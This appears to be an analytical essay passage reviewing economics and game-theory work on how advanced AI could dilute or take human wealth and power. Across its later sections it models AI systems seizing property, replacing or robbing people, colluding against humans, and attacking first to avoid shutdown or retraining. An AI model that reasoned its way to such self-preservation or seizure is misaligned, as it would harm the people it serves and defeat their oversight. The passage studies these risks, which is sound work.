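It matters whom the AI producers work for. A data centre that runs a hospital's records or streams films buys electricity on behalf of people, as nearly all data centres do today. The 1 per cent figure is alarming only if most of the other 99 per cent serves no human customer or owner, even indirectly. Alexander reassures his readers that an automated charity with odd goals would influence the economy only in proportion to the money it held, but people's influence would be limited in the same way.

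### Keeping agent markets apart

If people influence prices in proportion to their money, one remedy is to limit how much money AI agents can bring into the markets people depend on. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest something close to this in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They use "sandbox economy" for the markets where AI agents trade with one another, and "permeability" for how much events inside and outside those markets affect each other. Agents could have their own currency, and humans would oversee its exchange for ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, worry mainly about financial crashes. They point to the 2010 "flash crash", which researchers largely attribute to automated trading, and fear that a similar collapse among AI agents could spread to everyone else.

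Such an exchange could also protect the town's electricity. If AI producers could convert only $10,000 worth of their currency to buy power, the price would stay at $100 and people would keep their 900 megawatt-hours. But the power station would then earn $100,000 instead of $9 million, so its owner and the AI producers would both gain by evading the limit. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this kind of difficulty. No single company or government controls permeability, and they expect agent markets to grow into the human economy by default because coordination is hard. They also say a completely sealed sandbox would be useless because its agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses.

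A second proposal would give every user in the sandbox the same amount of agent currency, which their AI assistants would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power and data. Rich and poor users would then have equal purchasing power, unlike in an ordinary market. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered an auction fair if nobody preferred someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

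Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents might still bid more skilfully, and that people without an agent would need some other protection. They also expect agents that work for no particular person to outnumber personal assistants. If those agents could earn and keep currency, they might eventually outbid the assistants, even if all users started with equal allowances.

### Why GDP may not reveal the problem

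Imas and Barkan both ask whether output would fall, but people could become much poorer even if output rose sharply. If human consumption makes up 1 per cent of GDP and halves while everything else grows by 50 per cent, GDP rises by 49 per cent.

Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that GDP can be misleading even when people consume all output. Real GDP growth is the average growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by spending on it. In his example, people at first consume only food, and the supply of food grows by 5 per cent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1 per cent a year. Food becomes so plentiful that people spend a growing share of their income on music, so GDP growth falls towards 1 per cent. Yet people have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and they have music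 too.

GDP avoids this problem if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending between goods in the same proportions whether they are rich or poor, but people don't behave like that. Trammell grants that GDP works well for comparing countries in a given year, or the same country over time, but he objects to using it to compare possible futures.

This makes GDP a poor test of whether AI still depends on people. Robots that could build anything, including more robots, might multiply extremely fast. For comparison, Trammell notes that an octopus can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. He nevertheless gives even odds that GDP growth never exceeds about ten times its current rate. One possible reason is that people come to spend most of their income on things that robots can't multiply, such as natural beaches or the human touch. Banning those things would make GDP growth explode but leave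 people worse off. Slow growth could therefore mean that people are rich enough to spend their money on things like string quartets, even if robots could operate without people.

Trammell suggests tracking energy use to see how quickly an economy is consuming the resources available to it. To see how well off people are, he prefers a measure based on interest rates and on how much people would pay to reduce their risk of dying.

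## Ownership models: whether human shareholders would keep their share

A family with $1 million in shares that return 5 per cent a year after inflation can spend $50,000 a year without anyone working. If AI raises the return to 20 per cent, the family can spend $200,000 a year, or keep spending $50,000 while its wealth grows. If labour's share of income falls towards zero, as in Restrepo's model, nearly all income goes to owners like this family. They would gain from a fast-growing AI economy even if it didn't need their work, as long as they kept their shares and the companies paid out profits.

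### Living on capital income

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) ask who would receive that income. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth concentrates over the generations because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because extra tools are of little use without extra workers. When rich people accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. With robots that work without people, returns would no longer fall in this way, and wealth would keep concentrating among those who start out rich, save the most and invest the best.

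If everyone pays the same tax rate, avoids financial disasters, saves the same fraction and earns the same return, all fortunes grow at the same rate. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a version of this argument in which everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, so the distribution of wealth stays roughly as it was before the singularity. Trammell and Patel doubt that people would save equally or earn equal returns. They are concerned with inequality between people, but the same arithmetic applies between people and AI systems if AI systems can own capital.

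Albrecht disputes the premise that labour's share would fall to zero. He argues that this requires either perfect substitutes for people or capital that accumulates for ever. Capital can accumulate for ever only if each additional machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and give savers the return they require. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers require a 3 per cent return, a new machine must earn 33 per cent of its value a year, however many machines already exist. If it earns less, accumulation stops, perhaps when owners of capital receive 70 or 80 per cent of income.

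The objection matters because workers could live very well on the other 20 or 30 per cent of a much larger output. But obsolescence may be less of a limit than Albrecht suggests. If a chip loses 30 per cent of its value because a new one does the same work for 30 per cent less, it also costs less to replace.

### How the human ownership share changes

Suppose people no longer earn wages and consume a fraction *c* of their wealth each year. If their capital returns *r* after wear and tear, their wealth grows at *r* − *c*. Total capital grows at its own rate, *g*. The human ownership share, which is the part of all productive capital that belongs to people, therefore grows each year at

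*r* − *c* − *g*.

If *g* equals *r* and *c* is 2 per cent, the share shrinks by 2 per cent a year and halves in about 35 years.

While people own most capital, their consumption keeps total capital from growing as fast as its rate of return. The two rates are equal only if nobody consumes anything, as in von Neumann's economy without consumers. The 35-year figure therefore applies to people who already own very little while other owners reinvest everything.

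Suppose the starting share is higher, and that each year people consume a fraction *c* of their wealth and the other owners consume a fraction *m* of theirs. The ratio of people's capital to the other owners' capital then shrinks at the rate *c* − *m*. The return on capital doesn't affect this ratio because both groups earn the same return. If people consume 2 per cent a year and the other owners consume nothing, the ratio halves about every 35 years.

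| Human share at the start | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 93% | 64% | 20% |
| 90% | 55% | 14% | 2% |
| 50% | 12% | 2% | 0.2% |

If people own everything, their combined share can't fall, however much they consume, though one person may lose ground to another. The combined share falls only if non-human owners hold some of the capital and save more or earn more than people do. Sharma's *Growth Without Us* (2026) states the decline of the human share as a theorem.

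Higher returns for the other owners have the same effect as higher saving. If their capital earns 10 per cent and people's earns 8, and people also consume 2 per cent, the ratio of people's capital to theirs shrinks by 4 per cent a year and halves every 17 years. Trammell and Patel give reasons why rich investors outperform poor ones, and these could also favour AI investors over people. Most small investors can't buy into private firms, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent today. Even with equal saving and equal opportunities, investors who take close to the amount of risk that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run eventually own almost everything, so more cautious people would fall behind.

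A falling share doesn't by itself make people poor. Suppose capital returns 20 per cent, people consume 2 per cent of their wealth, and other owners hold nearly everything. People's share halves in 35 years, but in that time total capital grows about 1,000-fold and people's wealth about 500-fold. If capital returned only 2 per cent, people's wealth would stay level. In either case, though, if the price of land rises in step with total capital, people can afford half as much land as before.

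### An economy with two kinds of owner

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe how AI systems might become owners too. At first, people own the AI companies, which collect what their systems earn. Later, the systems control those earnings themselves, either because managers seeking higher profits give them control or because the AI takes it. If the AI respects human property, both sides accumulate machines in parallel, and the human share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Inequality among people might decline in this "dual economy", because the AI side would keep the gains from faster growth.

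Growiec and colleagues expect the human share to shrink but don't derive this, because they don't specify how much either side saves. The human share would shrink if AI owners consumed less than people or earned higher returns. An AI doesn't need food or a pension, so it could easily save more, but it might also spend its wealth on projects that produce nothing. Growiec and colleagues also warn that the two economies could come into conflict over energy, land and minerals. A sufficiently capable AI might then ignore human property altogether, although it could have its own reasons to respect it.

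The paper also suggests that people would need to own physical capital, such as chips and robots, rather than software. AI software can spread to any available hardware, so hardware becomes the scarce input once AI does all the essential work. Physical capital's share of income then rises towards 100 per cent, and software's share falls towards zero. In the long run, a shareholder in a data centre would be safer than a shareholder in a company that only wrote AI models.

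Automation may depend on people's savings until the income from machines can pay for its expansion. In *Robots Are Us*, the economy could shrink because wages funded all investment. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) examines when that dependence ends, and defines "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI can pay for further automation.

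Edhan and Hellman show that automation can strengthen breakaway even when it lowers output. For example, suppose output is 100 and further automation requires 20 of investment. Machines earn 60, of which their owners save 30 per cent, or 18. Workers earn 40 and save 10 per cent, or 4. Automation needs at least half of the workers' savings. If more automation then raises machine income to 70 while total output slips to 98, the owners save 21. If the investment requirement has risen only to 20.5, automation no longer needs anything from workers. Edhan and Hellman also find that investors may start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful, because the investors expect wages to fall.

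Breakaway ends the need for workers' savings, but not necessarily for human owners. The model separates income by its source, so the people who own machines could be providing all the savings. Humans would stop receiving machine income only if AI systems were able to keep it.

### Can an AI own anything?

A commenter under *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* points out that the existing system doesn't recognise AI property rights. Growiec and colleagues list several ways around this. Governments could make AI systems legal persons, companies could let AI systems sign agreements on the company's behalf, people could act as fronts for them, or the AI systems could operate illegally.

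Companies probably offer AI the easiest route to controlling property, since a company already owns property and signs contracts in its own name, and its directors could approve whatever an AI recommends. The shareholders would still be people, but their holdings could shrink without any new law. If two AI-run companies used their profits to buy each other's shares, and the human shareholders sold and spent the money, the companies would end up owning each other unless the law limited such purchases.

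Foundations already have no shareholders, and one whose human trustees approved everything its AI proposed would be close to an AI owner in practice. Trammell and Patel expect foundations and trusts to hold a growing share of all wealth, because they can commit to spending slowly. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, but Trammell and Patel say they can largely avoid this rule. A foundation that did follow it would grow more slowly than people who earned the same return and consumed 2 per cent of their wealth.

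If a government wanted to let AI systems own property directly, it would have to decide what counts as the owner. One model can run as thousands of copies, and its developer can alter or delete them. If each copy were a separate owner, an AI could create new owners at will. If all copies counted as one owner, an error by any of them could put their shared property at risk.

A government could instead forbid ownership by AIs, which would meet one of Korinek's conditions for human survival in his model. It would have to trace every chain of companies and foundations back to a person who benefits, and make sure the person isn't merely lending a name. The ban would also need to apply in many countries, since a country that allowed ownership by AIs could attract a great deal of capital.

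### Gains that go to newcomers

The essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that people would lose their share even in a peaceful transition that began with them owning everything. Its main comparison is with Europe's landowning aristocracy, which held most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocracy lost its dominance within one or two centuries because most of the new wealth came from factories, railways and other kinds of capital that had hardly existed before.

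Landowners could in theory have kept up by investing a little in everything, but according to the essay, this is hard even now. An index fund buys companies that are already listed, while much of the growth comes from new firms. Some of those firms need so little outside money that investors never get a large stake.

Owners also can't charge each customer the most that customer would pay. Suppose people own all the computers and rent them out for $100 an hour. An AI agent that can earn $150 with an hour of computing keeps $50 and can save it. To prevent this, the owners would have to know what an hour was worth to each customer. Feudal landlords came close to knowing what land was worth to each tenant, because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield, but they were much worse at guessing the profits of a cotton mill.

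The essay then argues that even a 1 per cent leak would erode the original owners' share geometrically as the economy grows. If people's wealth grew at 99 per cent of the economy's rate, they would still own 93 per cent of capital after the economy had grown 1,000-fold. At 90 per cent of the rate they would own half, and at 50 per cent they would own 3 per cent. A 1 per cent leak is therefore fairly harmless over that amount of growth, but the essay estimates that incumbents, both in the Industrial Revolution and today, receive less than half of the value created. Even in the worst of these cases, people would be about 30 times richer than at the start, and the essay accepts that living standards could rise enormously as the human share shrinks.

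The comparison with aristocrats has a serious gap, because the mill owners who displaced them were also people. They diluted the old families' share without reducing the human share. The same happens today when a start-up's founders become billionaires. Leaks reduce the human share only if AI systems can keep what they earn, and the essay assumes independent AI agents. It recommends preventing them from emerging, and says there is little direct economic reason to build them when companies could have agents that follow human wishes. A commenter disagrees, arguing that companies will build them anyway because an agent that can pursue long-term goals is worth more, just as an employee is.

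Commenters on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* also disagreed about the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that survived, and mentioned the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. Both sides could be right, since a family that escapes revolution can stay comfortable for centuries even as its share of national wealth shrinks.

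### Owners who can't control their companies

Shareholders may also lose control before they lose their shares. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that managers already know far more about a company than its investors do, and that an investor with small stakes in hundreds of companies has little reason to watch any one of them. AI managers would be quicker and better informed than human ones, and could coordinate with other AIs. Shareholders' votes might no longer have much effect.

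Weak control can speed up the loss of ownership. If managers divert 1 per cent of people's assets to AI owners each year, and people consume 2 per cent, a small human share halves in about 23 years, compared with 35 without the diversion. Catalini and colleagues describe a more extreme case in which poorly aligned agents become "parasitic", using more resources than they return and eventually crowding out consumption and investment.

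Shareholders can vote out directors and sue them, and courts can order a company to pay what it owes. These remedies work only if somebody notices the problem and can prove it. A commenter on the essay argues that AI advisers could do both. If people had AI systems as capable as any other and reliably on their side, owners would no longer be at an informational disadvantage. It would be as if aristocrats who held a given percentage of the capital in 1800 also had the complete loyalty of the same percentage of industrialists and workers. The commenter thinks people would then keep most of the capital, even without a ban on unaligned AI.

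Loyal advisers could close the gap in returns, but people would still consume part of their wealth. In the earlier table, people who begin with 99 per cent of capital still have 93 per cent after a century, which fits the commenter's claim. But the reply depends on people having such advisers. If nobody knows how to build an AI that is reliably loyal to its owner, hiring one AI to supervise another doesn't help much.

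For human shareholders to keep their share, the courts and police must also go on serving people. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* reports that the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to imagine AI dominating everything while property law stays stable. He thinks doomsday is more likely than a few people hoarding the capital. His objection also applies to the optimistic version of the ownership argument, since ordinary shareholders need stable property law as much as billionaires do.

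*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains how the state could stop serving people even if no AI seizes it. A co-author summarised part of the argument in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. People have power over the state because it relies on officials for thinking and on soldiers and police for enforcement, because citizens can revolt, and because elections give them a formal say. If AI takes over this work, the state will depend on people less in all of these ways, at roughly the same time as labour's share of income falls. The state would then have less reason to help a shareholder who had lost control of a company.

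Trammell and Patel expect that people can keep democratic control. They argue that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and AI may spread destructive abilities widely. Society could try to preserve enough of that power for ordinary people to demand a say, much as people who no longer do physical work go to the gym to stay strong.

The co-author objects that biological weapons, an example Trammell and Patel mention, mostly threaten people, and would threaten a state less and less as machines came to run it. If such threats did work, the state would have a reason to keep its human population small and closely guarded. This objection seems strong against relying on violence but weaker against relying on democracy, which also rests on laws and habits that may outlast the conditions that produced them. The co-author adds that economists treat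 people's wants as fixed, although culture shapes them. If AI came to produce most of the culture, owners could keep all their legal powers and use them against their own interests.

### How many people own capital

Even if people as a group kept everything, most would own very little. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. The last column below assumes that listed companies pay $10 trillion a year in dividends to about 130 million households.

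| American households, by wealth | Part of household shareholdings (2023) | Dividends per household |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | $4.2 million |
| Next 9% | 39% | $330,000 |
| Next 40% | 6% | $12,000 |
| Poorest half | 1% | $1,500 |

The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their homes. Trammell and Patel think automation would add little to the value of an ordinary house, because houses aren't used to make chips, robots or energy. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so land accounts for little of what most homes are worth. But homeowners, like the farmers who owned their fields, can still stay where they are when rents rise, provided they can pay the taxes.

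The prospects for poorer countries are worse. They have been catching up by importing equipment for workers whose labour had been underused. If machines do the work, each country's income will depend mainly on how much capital it starts with. Minerals and land won't necessarily help, because natural resources bring in only around 5 per cent of global income. Foreigners also own much of the developing world's natural resources, including about half of South Africa's.

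Charity might still provide for everyone if growth were fast enough. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* supposes that American billionaires give 1 per cent of their wealth to foreigners. Their wealth would have to double 16 times, a roughly 70,000-fold increase, before that 1 per cent could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. At 30 per cent growth a year, this would take about 42 years. The calculation measures wealth by how much of people's needs it can meet, so reaching that level would take longer if food and land became expensive. It also assumes that the billionaires would want to give.

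### Capital grants and taxes

Universal basic capital would give everyone a stake in productive capital. Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal to require large companies to transfer part of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to citizens. If the fund owned a fifth of the companies in the table, it would receive $2 trillion a year, or about $15,000 per household. That is ten times what households in the poorer half would get from their own shares.

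The stakes would have to be impossible to sell, because many people would otherwise sell them and spend the money. In an economy without wages, a family that did this could never earn enough to buy another stake. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how quickly people with little wealth can spend it.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas favours a sovereign wealth fund that gives people a stake in capital, and mentions existing funds in Alaska and the United Arab Emirates. He thinks such a fund would discourage investment less than a tax on AI companies. Whether it would depends on how the fund gets its shares. If it took a fifth of every new company without paying, founders would respond much as they would to a tax, but if it bought the shares, it would need money from somewhere else.

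Governments could instead leave capital with its current owners, tax the income from it and pay everyone a basic income. In Growiec and colleagues' framework, this can produce the same after-tax incomes as universal basic capital. But basic income payments rise only if politicians keep raising them, whereas a stake in capital grows by itself. Rich owners would also have reasons to hide their capital and lobby for smaller payments. A tax on the use of AI models could help for a while, but would raise less revenue as income moved from software to hardware.

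Albrecht argues that a capital tax would hurt workers as long as people still earn wages. Suppose savers insist on a 4 per cent return after tax. If the government takes half, companies have to pay 8 per cent before tax, so they install only machines that earn that much. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. A worldwide tax would also lower wages, since savers could spend their money instead of investing it.

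The objection is strongest during the transition and weakens as wages disappear. Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth, but think limiting inequality would justify that. In a note added in January 2026, they say that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, wouldn't discourage saving in a simple model of a fully automated economy. But it wouldn't stop ownership from concentrating. A tax on land and other natural resources wouldn't slow growth, but it can't raise more than those resources earn.

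Capital can also leave a country that taxes it. If two countries start with equal amounts and one raises its tax, investors can put all their new money into the other. At a 5 per cent return, the second country would have twice as much capital as the first in about ten years, and at 100 per cent in less than a year. Robots that need no local workers could operate almost anywhere, including at sea or in space. Trammell and Patel therefore think that a capital tax would need international agreement, and that agreement would be harder to reach because a tax haven could soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

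If AI systems also owned capital, the tax's effect would depend heavily on whether they paid it. A tax on people's capital alone, paid out to people who spend the money, would raise human consumption and make the human share fall faster. If people consumed 5 per cent of their capital each year instead of 2, a small share would halve every 14 years.

A tax on all capital would work differently, because AI owners would pay part of it. If people receive all the revenue and consume a fraction *c* of their wealth each year, while AI owners consume nothing, a yearly tax at rate *t* would make the human share settle at *t*/*c*, provided *t* is less than *c*. If people consume 2 per cent, a 1 per cent tax would hold the human share at one half. A 0.1 per cent tax would hold it at 5 per cent, but the government would then have to collect most of the revenue from AI systems that owned the other 95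 per cent.

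## Game theory: whether a stronger party gains by leaving people productive

A government must be stronger than AI owners to tax them, and stronger than a company to make it pay its human shareholders. If an AI could take everything people own, people would keep their property only while the AI gained more by leaving it with them. Economists have studied the same choice in kings and bandits. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, applies their reasoning in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) to a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. Thompson goes through four cases, most of which leave people in a weaker position than the case before.

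### Sanctions and rivals

At first, people can still punish theft, for example by cutting the AI's electricity or keeping a deposit it paid as a guarantee of good behaviour. The AI decides whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and people decide how to respond. Suppose people would lose 3 by punishing a theft. If they lose 5 from the theft itself, they will punish it, so the AI buys the zinc. If they lose only 2, they will put up with it, so the AI steals. Thompson compares this to the way societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much.

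An AI could exploit that tolerance by stealing 2 at a time. But Thompson's version has only one round. If people expected a hundred such thefts, they would have reason to punish the first one even at a loss.

In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. If the local AI takes everything, people move some of their zinc production to the area of a rival that takes less. The local AI may therefore prefer to "skim", taking little enough that production stays. It never buys zinc, because skimming is always more profitable.

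The ability to leave best protects people who can take their livelihood with them, such as programmers. It protects farmers less because they can't move their land. This protection also requires a rival that wants newcomers and doesn't collude with the local AI.

### An AI with a stake in human output

Next, Thompson considers a case in which one AI controls everything and people can neither punish it nor leave. He argues that they may still avoid the worst outcome, because the AI now has what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest, a stake in its subjects' output that gives a ruler reason to take only part of it. A bandit who lives off the same village every year will go hungry if he takes the seed corn, while one who passes through only once loses nothing by taking it.

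How much the AI takes depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit that arrives next period. Suppose seizing everything yields S once and s in every later period, while taxing yields T every period. The AI taxes if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is what it gains now by seizing everything. The left-hand side is the discounted fall in what it can seize later.

Thompson gives no figures, so suppose people mine 10 units of zinc a period. A tax of 6 leaves them 4, which is enough to keep them working. If the AI takes all 10, they mine only 2 in later periods, and it takes those too. The condition becomes 8δ ≥ 4, so the AI taxes people if its discount factor is at least 0.5.

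Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass this test easily, because software has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. But if even a long-lived AI faces a 60 per cent chance each period of losing control to a rival, its discount factor can't exceed 0.4, and it should seize the zinc while it can. Fast growth also lowers the discount factor. An AI that can double its resources every period values a unit next period at half a unit today, however long it expects to live. If it can triple them, it values that unit at a third, and it does better by seizing the zinc.

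A ruler with a large stake in its subjects' total output may also limit its own power. Thompson suggests that an AI could commit to a fixed tax schedule so that people feel safe enough to invest, which would give the AI more to tax.

He applies the same logic to slavery. A patient AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education if that increased what it could extract from them. This would be a strong economic tie, but it would protect people only as far as they produce. The AI would have no reason to feed someone too old or ill to work, unless letting that person starve made the other workers work less.

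### If machines can mine the zinc

The argument so far assumes that less zinc is mined when people work less. In Thompson's model, the AI cannot replace them with machines. The extension below adds that option, but the extension and its numbers are not Thompson's.

Suppose machines on the same site would also mine 10 units a period, and running them costs 3. The AI would then earn 7 a period from machines, compared with 6 from taxing people. The table shows what each choice is worth to the AI today, counting all future periods. In the last column, the AI must first spend 15 to build the machines.

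| Discount factor | Seize | Tax | Replace people | Replace people after spending 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | −6.25 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 | 14 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 60 | 70 | 55 |
| 0.95 | 48 | 120 | 140 | 125 |

If the machines cost nothing to build, replacing people yields 7 per period and taxing them yields 6, so replacement is better at every discount factor. Even a patient AI no longer has a reason to keep taxing people. It would do better still by seizing everything first, which yields 10 once, and then running machines for 7 per period.

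If the machines cost 15 to build, the AI seizes the zinc when its discount factor is below 0.5, taxes people when it is between 0.5 and about 0.93, and replaces them when it is higher. People are therefore safe only from a moderately patient AI. Thompson warns that designing AI systems to care only about the short term could backfire, because impatient systems seize more. That is right in his model, but in this one a very patient AI is dangerous too, and he expects a superintelligence to be very patient.

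The machines in the table need the site where people work. If zinc were plentiful elsewhere, the AI could tax the miners and run machines at another site, earning 13 a period. People are therefore at risk of being replaced mainly when something they use is scarce, as land is on Korinek's island.

People could also avoid being replaced by living on less. If they were willing to work for only 2.5 units, the AI could tax away 7.5 and would prefer them to machines. But then they could never keep more than the 3 units it costs to run the machines, which might not cover their food.

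Thompson anticipates part of this objection in a footnote on comparative advantage. He argues that even an AI that mines better than people might leave the mining to them, because its processing power is worth more in interstellar engineering or designing nanomachines. In the example, the machines' cost of 3 units would then have to include whatever they could earn elsewhere. If that raised the cost to 5, the AI would get only 5 from replacing people and would do better by taxing them.

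The argument from comparative advantage is good while machines are scarce, but the AI can build more of them. Noah Smith's argument about computing power has the same weakness. Comparative advantage therefore gives the AI a reason to tax people only while they cost less to keep than machines do.

Replacing people with machines also weakens the protection people get from competition between AIs, since no AI would compete for miners it didn't need. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't impose sanctions, people can't leave, and the AI is impatient. If machines can replace people, the AI doesn't have to be impatient.

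### Payment for output that doesn't exist yet

In Thompson's last case, which draws on economist Peter Leeson's study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa, the AI meets people only once, so it has no future taxes to lose. People first choose how much to mine. If they mine a large surplus, the AI steals it. If they mine only what they need, there is little to steal, and the AI either ignores them or pays them for zinc they haven't mined yet.

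Suppose trading with people for zinc is worth 5 to the AI and ignoring them is worth 3. The zinc arrives later, so the AI pays in advance only if its discount factor is at least 3/5. Otherwise, people live at subsistence and the AI leaves them alone. This happens without an organised strike, because anyone who mined a surplus would lose it.

The result depends on assuming that the AI can't force people to work and can't take back what it paid them once they have delivered the zinc. Vaccinations would be fairly hard to take back, but machinery wouldn't. If the AI's own machines could supply zinc so cheaply that ignoring people was worth 5 or more to it, it would never pay them in advance. They would then live at subsistence, provided that the AI didn't want their land.

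Thompson also considers a self-sufficient superintelligence that has no use for anything people produce but harms them by accident, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, if both sides could agree on terms and enforce them. However, it would be hard to find a payment that it had any use for.

### Salib and Goldstein on contracts with AI

Thompson's AI either obeys human law or ignores it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask whether people could prevent a conflict with AI by changing the law. Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong.

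Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. If the AI's goals differ from the developer's, the developer has strong reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the state will help. An AI that foresees this has reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model this situation with these payoffs, in which a human "attack" includes shutting the AI down.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
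|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to be shut down. A peace treaty doesn't help either, because a breach might leave no court to hear the case.

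Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. An AI could develop a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Each exchange is small enough for a court to enforce, and in their model it gives each side a payoff of 3. Attacking a peaceful partner yields 5,000 but ends all trade, and after 1,667 exchanges the total from trade exceeds that.

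The calculation leaves out discounting, which they say would in general just increase the number of exchanges needed. But discounting can also keep trade from ever catching up with the gain from an attack. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, all of them together are worth at most 3,000. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, trade with people has to bring the AI about 250 a year, or 5 per cent of what it could gain from an attack. For an AI that can double its resources every year, the figure is 50 per cent.

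People would also have to stay useful. Salib and Goldstein accept that the peaceful outcome requires trade with no known end date. If both sides knew when human work would become worthless, each would plan to attack just before that date. Expecting this, each would want to attack a little earlier, and the same reasoning would repeat until both had reason to attack now. People could sell their land and minerals to AIs for a time, but Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this reason for peace disappears once the resources are sold.

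They base their case for lasting trade on Smith's argument from comparative advantage. The argument works if AI is short of chips, but an AI short of energy would rather take the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark." They apply it only to moderately powerful AI, meaning AI that can't be sure of defeating humanity. A superintelligence might still belong in that group if people remained useful to it.

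Salib and Goldstein cite several studies of people to support the idea that trade discourages violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are evidence that commerce can change behaviour, but in both cases neither group could replace the other with machines.

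Giving AI systems property rights can also shrink the share of capital that humans own. The proposal therefore lowers the risk of a sudden attack but raises the risk that human ownership is gradually diluted. That may be worthwhile if the AI is strong enough to attack, but not if people can safely control it without such rights. Property also gives an AI something to lose, so courts could fine it for breaking the law, much as people punish theft in Thompson's first case.

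Even after the reform, peace isn't the only equilibrium. If either side expects an attack, its best response is to attack first. Salib and Goldstein think passing the reform would help by showing AI systems that people intend to cooperate.

### Law among the AIs

All these arguments except the one from sanctions depend on people having something the AI wants to keep buying or taxing. The economist Robin Hanson makes a different argument in *Prefer Law to Values*. He compares people in a world of far more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire to. A retiree needs the locals to respect her property, but they don't have to value her skills or share her outlook. Hanson expects that people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" if robots use the same law with people that they use to keep peace among themselves.

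Hanson states this as a condition but doesn't explain there why robots would meet it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to his claims, argues at more length that law works because a large majority commits itself to helping whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a new majority in secret, and each person approached has good reason to report the plot. This doesn't require kindness, but it does require power to be spread out, because an AI stronger than everyone else combined wouldn't need to recruit anyone.

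Robbing one minority also makes it easier to rob the next. Suppose 100 equally strong AIs own 1 unit of wealth each and people own 5 units in total. If the AIs take everything from people and split it equally, each gains 0.05 units. If that precedent raises an AI's chance of losing its own property by more than about 5 percentage points, the AI is better off leaving people alone. The less people own, the less the AIs gain by robbing them, so a shrinking human share would make people safer in this one respect.

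AIs could, however, uphold the law among themselves and exclude people, as colonial settlers often upheld one another's titles to land they had seized from its inhabitants. The essay takes this danger seriously. The line between humans and AIs is easy to see, so each AI could expect the others to take its side without any prior agreement. It is also a natural place for the robbery to stop, and if no similar line divides the AIs, robbing people needn't make any of them fear being next. In the example, the risk to each AI then stays close to zero, and a gain of 0.05 is enough to make robbing people worthwhile.

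The essay recommends blurring the line between people and robots. People would be safer if there were many different kinds of robots, including mixtures of human and machine, and if people and robots formed friendships and traded with each other. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson similarly advises that people and robots live intermingled, so that alliances include both, and that they use the same institutions to keep the peace.

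It is hard to judge how well this would work. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* looks for evidence in the treatment of people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. The paper's guess, not based on close study, is that these people usually fare much better than they would without law, but human empathy may explain some of the difference. A superintelligence could probably also identify humans by their need for food and oxygen, whatever their legal status.

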